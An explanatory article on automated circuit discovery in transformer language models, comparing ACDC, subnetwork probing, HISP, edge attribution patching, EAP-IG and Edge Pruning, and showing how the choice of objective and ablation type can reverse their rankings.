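# How rankings of circuit discovery algorithms depend on the objective and the type of ablation

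## Circuits, output measures and replacement values

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a neural network, called a circuit, that produces one particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by taking apart their internal computation. The networks are mostly language models, and the behaviours are narrow, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments on individual components. Since 2023, several algorithms have automated the search, but researchers' rankings of them do not always agree. The rankings can depend on how researchers measure the distance between the circuit's output and the full model's, and on what they put in place of everything outside the circuit.

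### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). A transformer computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Its main components are attention heads, which carry information from one token position to a later one, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the information at each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, from which all later components take their input.

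Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Each term in that sum can be drawn as an edge in a graph whose nodes are the components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the factorized view of the transformer. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of this research, has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges. The number is so high partly because each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value, which together determine where the head looks and what it copies), each with its own incoming edges.

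A circuit is a subset of these edges. To test one, researchers run the model on a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and ablate every edge outside the circuit: they replace the signal on it so that it no longer carries its normal information. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the input to a node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where the sum runs over all edges into $v$, $i_e$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not, $z_u$ is the output of node $u$, and $z'_u$ is the replacement. With every $i_e$ at 1 this is the ordinary model. The term $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, not in an untouched one, so a node inside the circuit may receive a mixture of normal and replaced signals, and it passes on whatever it computes from the mixture.

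Some studies ablate whole nodes, which is less precise than ablating edges. Ablating a node replaces its output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes what only one component receives. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who specify a circuit as a set of edges should also test it by ablating edges.

### The tasks

A task consists of clean prompts, corrupted versions of them in which the behaviour is absent or different, and a way to measure the behaviour. Four tasks recur in the comparisons.

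The indirect object identification (IOI) task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right completion is "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3% of prompts. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. They made corrupted prompts by filling the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task, partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

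*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the Greater-Than task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should favour two-digit endings above 32. Because many completions are correct, the measure is a probability difference, calculated as the total probability of all endings above the start year minus the total probability of the rest. It runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages about 0.82. In the corrupted prompts, the start year ends in "01", which makes nearly every ending valid and so removes the need to favour later years.

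The Docstring task uses a smaller model, a four-layer attention-only transformer. The prompt starts with a Python function definition such as `def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):`, followed by a docstring with one line for `state`, one for `size`, and then a bare `:param`. The correct next token is "shape", the next argument in the definition. The corrupted prompts keep this format but randomize the variable names. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak worked out the circuit by hand in 2023.

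Induction means continuing a repeated pattern. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" the model should produce "ley". In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) studied induction in a two-layer attention-only model with 305 edges. They had no end-to-end circuit from earlier work to compare against, so they judged circuits by their output and number of edges.

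### What replaces the ablated signal

Zero ablation sets the signal to a vector of zeros. It is the simplest option, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, and removing the offset can break computation unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of prompts matters. If a head outputs a name, for example, averaging removes the name's identity but preserves the fact that it is a name. Ordinary IOI prompts always repeat one name, and the model uses that repetition to solve the task. Averaging over them would have preserved this information, so Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names.

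Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another prompt, usually the corrupted partner of the clean prompt. Papers also call it random, corrupted, counterfactual or interchange ablation, or an interchange intervention. "Activation patching" and "causal tracing" refer to the same operation, though some authors reserve these terms for single components and others use "patching" for any replacement. Miller and colleagues describe the path patching that Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit as resample ablation applied to edges.

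Mean and resampled activations can have very different effects on a model. Miller and colleagues describe a task in which Pythia 2.8B, an open model, has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the entire model, accuracy fell to roughly 33%, the rate of guessing, because the average doesn't indicate any particular sport. When they replaced everything with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those activations indicate a specific wrong answer.

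Resample ablation also covers a range of settings, because it removes only the information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored the clean outputs of single heads during corrupted IOI runs to find the heads that recovered the right answer. When the corruption changed the repeated name, the test missed most of the three "Name Mover" heads, which write the answer. When it changed the first two names in the sentence instead, almost every variant of the test found all three. A report of resample ablation is therefore incomplete without a description of the corrupted prompts.

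### Measuring the output

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole probability distributions. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the circuit with everything else ablated, $x$ the clean prompt and $t$ a token in the vocabulary, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) = \sum_t p_G(t \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_G(t \mid x)}{p_H(t \mid x)}$$

which researchers average over the prompts. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Nobody has to specify a right answer, so it applies to any next-token prediction. Conmy and colleagues preferred it for that reason and because it was the most robust of the objectives they tried, though they found it less effective on Docstring.

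Logit difference looks at two tokens only:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{correct}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{wrong})$$

On the IOI prompt above, the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda recommend this metric for localization because it cancels out the effects of components that do something more general. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the logit difference, but it can change the KL divergence.

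To say how good a circuit is, one has to relate its logit difference to the model's. Miller and colleagues write the percentage of logit difference recovered as

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}(\text{circuit})}{\mathrm{LD}(\text{full model})} \times 100$$

Wang and colleagues' circuit falls 0.46 short of the model's average of 3.56, so it recovers 87%. The percentage can exceed 100 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, and it can be negative. It also depends on whether one averages over prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, or divides for each prompt and then averages.

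Hanna and colleagues' 2024 paper on EAP-IG, a gradient-based discovery algorithm, uses a different scale, $(m-b')/(b-b')$. Here $m$ is the circuit's score on the task's own measure, and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. The two scales nearly agree on IOI, because the corrupted prompts leave both names about equally likely and $b'$ is close to zero. They differ on Greater-Than, where the "01" prompts push the model towards years before the original start year. This makes $b'$ negative, so a circuit with no preference either way still gets a score above zero.

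### Faithfulness and AUROC

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's output. Any of the measures above can express it. Conmy and colleagues report two for the hand-found Greater-Than circuit, which had a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84% for the full model, and a KL divergence of 0.078. The full model's score is an obvious target for the probability difference, but a KL divergence has a minimum of zero and no natural maximum, so it is hard to interpret without another circuit's for comparison. Faithfulness also doesn't measure redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over their role. A circuit can therefore look faithful while leaving out backup heads that the model would use if others were ablated.

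The other common score measures how well an algorithm classifies edges as inside or outside a reference circuit, which is assumed to be correct. Researchers either found this reference circuit by hand or built it into a small model. The score does not depend on the discovered circuit's output. Loosening the algorithm's threshold makes it accept more edges, which raises both the share of reference circuit edges it finds and the share of other edges it wrongly accepts. The score is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second, called the AUROC (or AUC in some papers). A perfect ordering of the edges scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

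AUROC is a lenient measure when circuits are small. In Conmy and colleagues' version of Docstring, the reference circuit has 37 edges out of 1,377. An algorithm that found all 37 along with 67 wrong ones would have a false-positive rate of only 5%, although nearly two thirds of the edges it selected would be wrong. The score is also only as reliable as the reference circuit, and Conmy and colleagues concede that hand-found circuits probably include superfluous edges and miss important ones.

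### Finding circuits and scoring them

A discovery algorithm needs an output measure and an ablation to decide which edges to keep. The output measure defines its objective, such as low KL divergence, and the ablation sets the replacement values for the edges it tries to remove. Evaluating the resulting circuit also requires an output measure and an ablation, which need not match those used in discovery. Several of the studies above make these four choices differently.

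| Study | Discovery objective | Discovery ablation | Evaluation metric | Evaluation ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, IOI by hand | Logit difference | Resample | Logit difference | Mean |
| Hanna and colleagues, Greater-Than by hand | Probability difference | Resample | Probability difference | Resample |
| Conmy and colleagues, main comparison on language-model tasks | KL divergence | Resample | AUROC | None; the reference circuit is fixed |
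| Conmy and colleagues, induction | KL divergence | Resample or zero | KL divergence and number of edges | Same as in discovery |
| Hanna and colleagues, EAP-IG | Task measure or KL divergence | Resample | Task measure, normalized | Resample |

The scores in the AUROC row depend indirectly on the type of ablation. Scoring involves no ablation, but researchers used some type of ablation to find the reference circuit. Miller and colleagues warn that overlap with that circuit can be misleading if the algorithm being tested used a different type.

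Two objectives, two output metrics and three ablations at each stage give 36 possible settings for a single task. Most papers vary one of these choices and hold the rest fixed. Miller and colleagues, for example, took the hand-found IOI circuit as given and varied only how they scored it. Conmy and colleagues went a little further in an appendix, testing every combination of two discovery objectives and two discovery ablations, but they scored all the resulting circuits against the same references.

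A rank reversal occurs when one algorithm scores better than another under one setting of the grid and worse under a different setting, on the same model and task. Changes in the scores that keep their order do not count.

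## How the algorithms choose edges

With 32,491 edges, GPT-2 small has 2 to the power of 32,491 possible circuits, far too many to test. Discovery algorithms take shortcuts through this search. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the underlying problem as

$$\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[D\big(p_G(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_C(\cdot\mid x,x')\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ge c$$

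Here $x$ is a clean prompt, $x'$ is its corrupted partner, $p_G$ is the full model's output distribution and $p_C$ is the circuit's. $|C|$ and $|G|$ are the numbers of edges in the circuit and the full model, and $c$ is the sparsity, the minimum share of edges that the circuit must leave out. $D$ is the discovery objective. The replacement value has no separate symbol because $p_C$ already depends on the values that arrive along the ablated edges.

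The algorithms below approximate the solution in different ways. Two of them, subnetwork probing and HISP, were developed for other problems. The versions adapted for circuit discovery use a different objective and a different type of ablation from the originals.

### ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues proposed, starts from the whole model and removes edges one at a time, without ever restoring one it has removed for good. The user supplies a graph of the model, clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm then works as follows:

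1. Run the full model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Let $H$, the current circuit, be the whole graph, and order its nodes from output to input.
3. Take the next node $v$ and one of its parents $w$ (a node that feeds into $v$). Remove the edge from $w$ to $v$ temporarily, so that $v$ receives $w$'s stored corrupted output. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
4. Run $H_{\text{new}}$ on the clean prompts. If $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$, make the removal permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.
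5. Repeat for $v$'s other parents, then for the remaining nodes, and return $H$.

The test compares the new circuit's KL divergence from the full model with the current circuit's. Each removal can therefore raise the divergence by almost $\tau$, and many small increases can add up to a large one. If removing an edge brings the output closer to the full model's, the difference is negative and the algorithm always removes the edge.

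Whether an edge stays also depends on which edges the algorithm has already removed, so the order in which it visits the parents matters. Conmy and colleagues treat this order as a hyperparameter, which the user sets before the run. They normally went from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. On induction, they got better results by visiting each layer's heads in increasing order.

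A toy model in the same paper shows how the order can change the circuit. It has two attention heads with outputs $x$ and $y$, and an MLP that computes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The MLP acts as an OR gate, outputting 1 if either head outputs 1. When both heads output 1, zero-ablating either one alone changes nothing. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first and then has to keep the other, so it finds only one of the two inputs. It would find the other input if the order were reversed, even with the same objective, ablation and threshold.

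The objective enters ACDC only through the test in step 4. For any objective $F$ where lower values are better, the test becomes $F(H_{\text{new}}) - F(H) < \tau$. (The general formula printed in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which contradicts its own KL test.) Logit difference and probability difference have to be negated first, because higher values of these are better. This version rewards a circuit for exceeding the full model's score. Conmy and colleagues also tried a test that penalizes any departure from that score,

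$$|F(H_{\text{new}})-F(G)| - |F(H)-F(G)| < \tau,$$

and one that keeps every edge whose removal changes the score substantially in either direction, $|F(H_{\text{new}})-F(H)| < \tau$. They had trouble with logit difference under all of these tests.

Switching to zero ablation changes only the replacement value in step 3, but the same $\tau$ can then give a circuit of a very different size. On Docstring, with logit difference as the objective and $\tau = 0.067$, Conmy and colleagues got 98 edges with resample ablation and 177 with zero ablation. Comparisons therefore usually run ACDC with a range of thresholds.

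Each test requires a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output), and each threshold requires a new search. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 50 IOI prompts in 8 minutes on an A100 GPU, using a simplified graph that didn't split heads into query, key and value. Larger runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

### Subnetwork probing

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) introduced subnetwork probing (SP) to test whether a language model encodes linguistic properties, such as each word's part of speech. The usual method was to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. But a powerful probe may learn the task itself, in which case its success reveals little about the model. SP instead leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns which of them to switch off, looking for a part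 of the model that already performs the task.

Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is either on or off, because there is no slope to follow. SP therefore gives each switch a mask value $\mu$ between 0 and 1. Each mask has a trainable parameter $\theta$, and at each training step the algorithm draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\theta\Big)\right),\qquad \mu=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s-0.1)\big)$$

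where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the values separate. The second formula stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then clips it, which allows a mask to be exactly 0 or exactly 1 during training. This is called the hard concrete distribution.

Training minimizes the task loss plus $\lambda R(\theta)$, where $R$ is the average probability that a mask is above zero. A larger $\lambda$ switches off more of the model. Cao and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then held it constant. By default, each mask controlled the weights of one neuron, and a mask of 0 set those weights to zero.

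Conmy and colleagues made three changes to SP so that they could compare it with ACDC. They removed the probe. They replaced the task loss with KL divergence from the full model's output, or with the task's own measure when ACDC used that too. They also applied the masks to the outputs of components instead of to weights, and made each mask interpolate between the normal and the corrupted signal:

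$$\mu_u\, z_u + (1-\mu_u)\, z'_u$$

Setting the corrupted signal $z'_u$ to zero is closer to the original method. The objective is the loss function, and the replacement value is one end of the interpolation, so both affect every training step.

After training, the algorithm rounds every mask to 0 or 1. This can change the output, since a component with a mask of 0.4 contributes a mixture of the two signals during training but only the corrupted signal afterwards. The user controls the size of the circuit indirectly through $\lambda$. For induction, Conmy and colleagues used 32 values from 0.01 to 250, with a separate training run for each.

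SP returns a set of components rather than edges, so Conmy and colleagues built a circuit by including every edge between the components that remained. They suggested an edge-based version as one way to search over many edges more efficiently. Edge-SP gives each edge its own mask, so it can keep two components while removing the connection between them.

### HISP

Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig introduced the head importance score for pruning (HISP) in 2019 as a way to remove attention heads from a model. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a factor $\xi_h$, equal to 1 in the normal model, and calculated how sensitive the loss $L$ was to that factor. As Conmy and colleagues restate it, the score over $n$ prompts is

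$$I_h=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left|\frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x_i)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x_i)}\right|$$

where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x_i)$ is the head's output on prompt $x_i$. The gradient describes the effect of turning the head down slightly, and HISP uses it as an estimate of the effect of removing the head completely.

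Conmy and colleagues generalized the score to

$$I_C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left|\big(C(x_i)-C(x'_i)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|$$

where $F$ is the chosen objective and $C$ can be a head's query, key or value vector or the output of an MLP. The replacement value enters through $C(x'_i)$, the component's activation on the corrupted prompt, and this term disappears for zero ablation. They also normalized the scores by layer, as Michel and colleagues had done.

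The algorithm keeps the $k$ components with the highest scores. It calculates the scores only once, because the same ranking gives circuits of every size.

As with SP, the circuit includes every edge between the remaining components, which can add many edges. Heimersheim and Janiak's manual circuit for Docstring has eight heads. It has 464 edges if all connections between the heads count, and 37 if only the individually specified connections do. A node-based algorithm that found exactly the right heads would therefore still include hundreds of edges that are not in the more specific reference circuit. Conmy and colleagues also scored the algorithms on which nodes they found, which they considered fairer to SP and HISP.

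### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies almost the same calculation to edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, based it on attribution patching, a method that Neel Nanda had proposed for approximating many patching experiments at once. The quantity they wanted was the change in the objective $L$ when one edge carries its corrupted signal and the rest of the model runs normally. Measuring this directly takes a forward pass for every edge, so EAP estimates it from the gradient. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the estimate is

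$$\Delta_e L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(x)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the objective with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. This is the first term of a Taylor expansion, which treats the objective as a straight line between the two signals.

The input to $v$ is a sum, so changing one incoming signal has the same effect as changing the total by the same amount. EAP can therefore use a single gradient at $v$ for all of $v$'s incoming edges. It needs one forward pass on the corrupted prompts, one forward pass on the clean prompts, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients at every node. The score of each edge is then a product of stored vectors. EAP takes the absolute value of the score for each prompt pair, averages over the pairs, and keeps the $k$ edges with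 the highest averages. As a result, an edge that raises the objective on some prompts and lowers it on others can rank highly.

The method differentiates the objective. KL divergence can't serve as the objective because its gradient is zero when the model runs normally, so Syed and colleagues used each task's own measure. The type of ablation affects only the replacement value $z'_u$, so switching from resample to zero ablation would change the difference vector for each edge but none of the gradients.

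Unlike ACDC, EAP evaluates each edge with the rest of the model intact and never checks what happens when several edges are missing. In the OR-gate model, the gradient is zero for both heads when both output 1, so an algorithm that relies on this gradient can miss both. Conmy and colleagues found that HISP missed both heads.

The straight-line estimate can also be inaccurate for individual edges. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores on Docstring with the measured effects of patching each edge and found only a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). Some of the largest errors came from edges whose effect levelled off as the signal moved towards its corrupted value. They suggested running EAP first to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

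Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to nonlinear computation later in the network rather than to the activation function of the patched component. They added the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score. This takes one additional backward pass. For large changes, they divided $\delta$ into smaller steps and corrected each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They recommend using the correction only for components whose estimates appear unreliable. The correction refines attribution scores but does not address how to select a circuit from them.

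EAP's main advantage is that the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of edges the way ACDC's does. ACDC tests each edge once, so its number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues point out. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues claim that the number of forward passes in ACDC grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but this appears to be a mistake.

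### EAP with integrated gradients

The gradient at the clean prompt can be zero even when an activation affects the objective. Suppose the objective depends on an activation $a$ through $\min(a, 1)$, and $a$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing its clean value with the corrupted one lowers the objective from 1 to 0. But the function is flat at $a = 3$, so EAP gives the activation a score of zero.

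Hanna and colleagues addressed this problem with integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017 to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. The method averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. In the example, five steps give points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated change is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. This is still too small in magnitude, since the true change is $-1$, but the activation no longer looks irrelevant.

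EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) gives an edge from $u$ to $v$ the score

$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\;\frac1S\sum_{k=1}^{S}\nabla_v L\!\left(\mathbf{x}'+\frac{k}{S}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\right)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts as embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. $S$ is the number of steps. The algorithm runs the model on each blend of the two prompts and averages the gradients. With one step, the only input is the clean prompt and the formula is the same as EAP's.

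Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. To choose this number, they ran discovery with 2 to 50 steps and scored all the resulting circuits in the same way. On the three tasks they tried, any number above two gave similarly faithful circuits. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended 20 to 300 steps for integrated gradients in general. Hanna and colleagues suggest that circuit discovery may not need an accurate estimate, or that fewer steps suffice because clean and corrupted prompts are more alike than, for example, a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline.

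The averaging also makes KL divergence usable, because its gradient is generally not zero on blended prompts. The last of the five steps uses the clean prompt, where the gradient is still zero, so only the other four contribute. Hanna and colleagues tested one version of EAP-IG with the task's own measure as the objective and another with KL divergence.

Researchers have also used the name for versions that interpolate activations. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed one in 2024 for circuits made of learned features instead of heads and MLPs. It keeps the prompt clean and moves the output of $u$ in steps from its corrupted value to its clean value, recording the gradient at $v$. Components that run in parallel can share a pass, but changing an early component alters the later ones, so the algorithm has to treat each layer separately. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers, 12 MLPs and the input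 embeddings, so five steps would take about 125 runs instead of 5.

AutoCircuit, the software from Miller and colleagues, avoids this extra computation by interpolating all the activations at once. According to Hanna and colleagues, who examined its code, it blends each component's current output with its corrupted output. This is an approximation, because a later component's current output already reflects the changes to earlier ones. Hanna and colleagues found that their version was about as good as the slower version from Marks and colleagues, and that averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts came close to both. Two studies that report results for "EAP-IG" may therefore have used different algorithms.

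The choice of path also affects how the replacement value enters the calculation. In Hanna and colleagues' version, the corrupted prompt determines both the difference $z'_u - z_u$ and the blended inputs. For zero ablation, one could replace $z'_u$ with zeros, but the gradients would still come from blends of two prompts. When the algorithm interpolates activations instead, the path can end at zeros, averages or any other replacement.

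Hanna and colleagues also changed how the algorithm turns scores into a circuit. Syed and colleagues took the highest-scoring edges, which can include edges that don't connect to the output. Hanna and colleagues instead start from the output and repeatedly add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. They then remove any node that receives no input from the circuit, so the final circuit can be smaller than the requested size. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, EAP's circuit shrank from 1,000 edges to 807. They used this method for both EAP and EAP-IG, so their version of EAP differs slightly from the one Syed and colleagues published.

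### Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning learns masks by gradient descent, as SP does, but gives every edge its own mask $\mu_e$. The mask replaces the on-or-off value $i_e$ in the formula for running a circuit and can take any value between 0 and 1 during training. Each node receives a different mixture of signals, so the model can no longer use a single residual stream. Bhaskar and colleagues so rewrote the transformer to store the outputs of all earlier components separately and add them up at each node's input, which requires more GPU memory.

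When they trained only edge masks, they had difficulty reaching high sparsity, so they also gave each node a mask and multiplied every edge's mask by the mask of the node it comes from. Setting a node's mask to zero removes all of its outgoing edges at once.

The loss function is the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, plus a term that controls sparsity:

$$\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

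Here $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ is the target. Training updates the masks to reduce the loss and updates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to increase it, so the pressure toward sparsity grows while $s$ is below $t$. In the GPT-2 experiments, $t$ rose steadily from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. The sparsity usually settled slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues used final targets of up to 1.1, although a circuit can leave out at most 100% of the model's edges.

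After training, the algorithm rounds each mask to 0 or 1. It picks the cutoff so that the share of masks rounded to 1 matches the average mask value, and this cutoff usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. The user can also choose a cutoff that produces an exact circuit size. Training involves random draws, so different runs can give different circuits. Across 12 random seeds, the circuits were about equally faithful, but most pairs shared only 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either circuit.

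As in SP, the objective is the loss function and the replacement value is one end of the interpolation. Bhaskar and colleagues used resample ablation for language models. For small transformers that the program Tracr had compiled from known algorithms, they used zero ablation, as Conmy and colleagues had done in some of their experiments.

Bhaskar and colleagues timed Edge Pruning, ACDC and EAP on an H100 GPU, using a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates and circuits that left out about 96.6% of the edges.

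| Algorithm | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | Not run |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes |

EAP's time grows with the number of prompts. Edge Pruning always takes 3,000 steps with 32 prompts per step, so its time barely changes. The table doesn't include the time needed to try several circuit sizes. EAP can produce circuits of every size from one set of scores, while ACDC needs a new run for each threshold and Edge Pruning normally needs one for each target. Edge Pruning can handle much larger models, but each run on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

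### Default settings

The published versions of these algorithms have different defaults. EAP's objective is the task's own metric, while Edge Pruning's is KL divergence. On IOI, EAP therefore looks for edges that affect the gap between the logits of two names, while Edge Pruning looks for a circuit that reproduces the probabilities of all tokens. If one published version does better than the other, the reason could be the objective or the search method.

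Every version designed or adapted for circuit discovery uses resample ablation on language models, but the corrupted prompts differ. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used prompts with three unrelated names, while Hanna and colleagues changed only the second appearance of the repeated name. Bhaskar and colleagues filled the same sentence template with values from another example in the dataset.

| Algorithm | Published by | Default objective | Default ablation | Unit | What sets the circuit size |
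|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Conmy and colleagues | KL divergence | Resample | Edge | Threshold $\tau$ |
| SP, original | Cao and colleagues | Loss on a labelled task | Zero | Neuron | Penalty $\lambda$ |
| SP, adapted | Conmy and colleagues | KL divergence | Resample | Node | Penalty $\lambda$, then rounding |
| HISP, original | Michel, Levy and Neubig | Model's loss | Zero | Attention head | Number of heads $k$ |
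| HISP, adapted | Conmy and colleagues | KL divergence or task measure | Resample | Node | Number of nodes $k$ |
| EAP | Syed and colleagues | Task measure | Resample | Edge | Number of edges $k$ |
| EAP-IG | Hanna and colleagues | Task measure or KL divergence | Resample | Edge | Number of edges, chosen greedily |
| Edge Pruning | Bhaskar and colleagues | KL divergence | Resample; zero for Tracr models | Edge | Sparsity target, then rounding |

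## Why a new objective or replacement value can reverse a ranking

Changing the objective or replacement values can reverse the ranking of two algorithms only if the change affects them differently. This can happen during scoring, when a new metric or ablation reverses the order of the same two circuits. It can also happen during discovery, because the algorithms use the objective and the replacement values in different ways. Small worked examples show how reversals can arise, without experiments or noisy data.

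### Two output measures, two orders

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens: the right answer, the wrong answer and one unrelated token. On some prompt, their logits are 4, 1 and 0. Circuit A reproduces the first two logits but raises the unrelated token's logit to 4. Circuit B changes only the right answer's logit, from 4 to 3.4.

| | Logits | Probabilities | Logit difference recovered | KL divergence |
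|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4, 1, 0 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | 100% | 0 |
| Circuit A | 4, 1, 4 | 48.8%, 2.4%, 48.8% | 100% | 0.58 |
| Circuit B | 3.4, 1, 0 | 89.0%, 8.1%, 3.0% | 80% | 0.013 |

The KL values follow from writing the divergence in terms of logits. If $g_t$ and $h_t$ are the logits of the model and the circuit, $p_t$ is the model's probability for token $t$, and $Z_G$ and $Z_H$ are the sums of the exponentiated logits, then

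$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)=\sum_t p_t\,(g_t-h_t)-\log\frac{Z_G}{Z_H}$$

The KL divergence is $0.017\times(-4)+0.652\approx 0.58$ for circuit A and $0.936\times 0.6-0.549\approx 0.013$ for circuit B. KL divergence therefore ranks B first, with a value about 45 times smaller than A's, although logit difference ranks A first.

Circuit A is as likely to produce the unrelated token as the right answer, but the logit difference doesn't include the unrelated token's logit. Which ranking is more useful depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Circuit A contains everything that makes the model prefer one name to the other, but it lacks whatever makes the model produce one of these two names rather than some other token.

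The same disagreement changes which circuit an algorithm finds. Suppose that removing edge 1 from the model gives circuit A, removing edge 2 gives circuit B, and ACDC's threshold is 0.05. If the objective is KL divergence, ACDC removes edge 2, which increases the divergence by 0.013, and keeps edge 1, whose removal would increase it by 0.58. If the objective is logit difference, ACDC removes edge 1, which leaves the logit difference unchanged, and keeps edge 2, whose removal would worsen it by 0.6.

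But the two measures often agree. On Docstring, Conmy and colleagues used both to score five circuits of different sizes. The full model had a mean logit difference of 0.48.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, KL objective, $\tau=0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, logit-difference objective, $\tau=0.067$ | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Hand-found, eight heads with all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
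| Hand-found, specified edges only | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, KL objective, $\tau=0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

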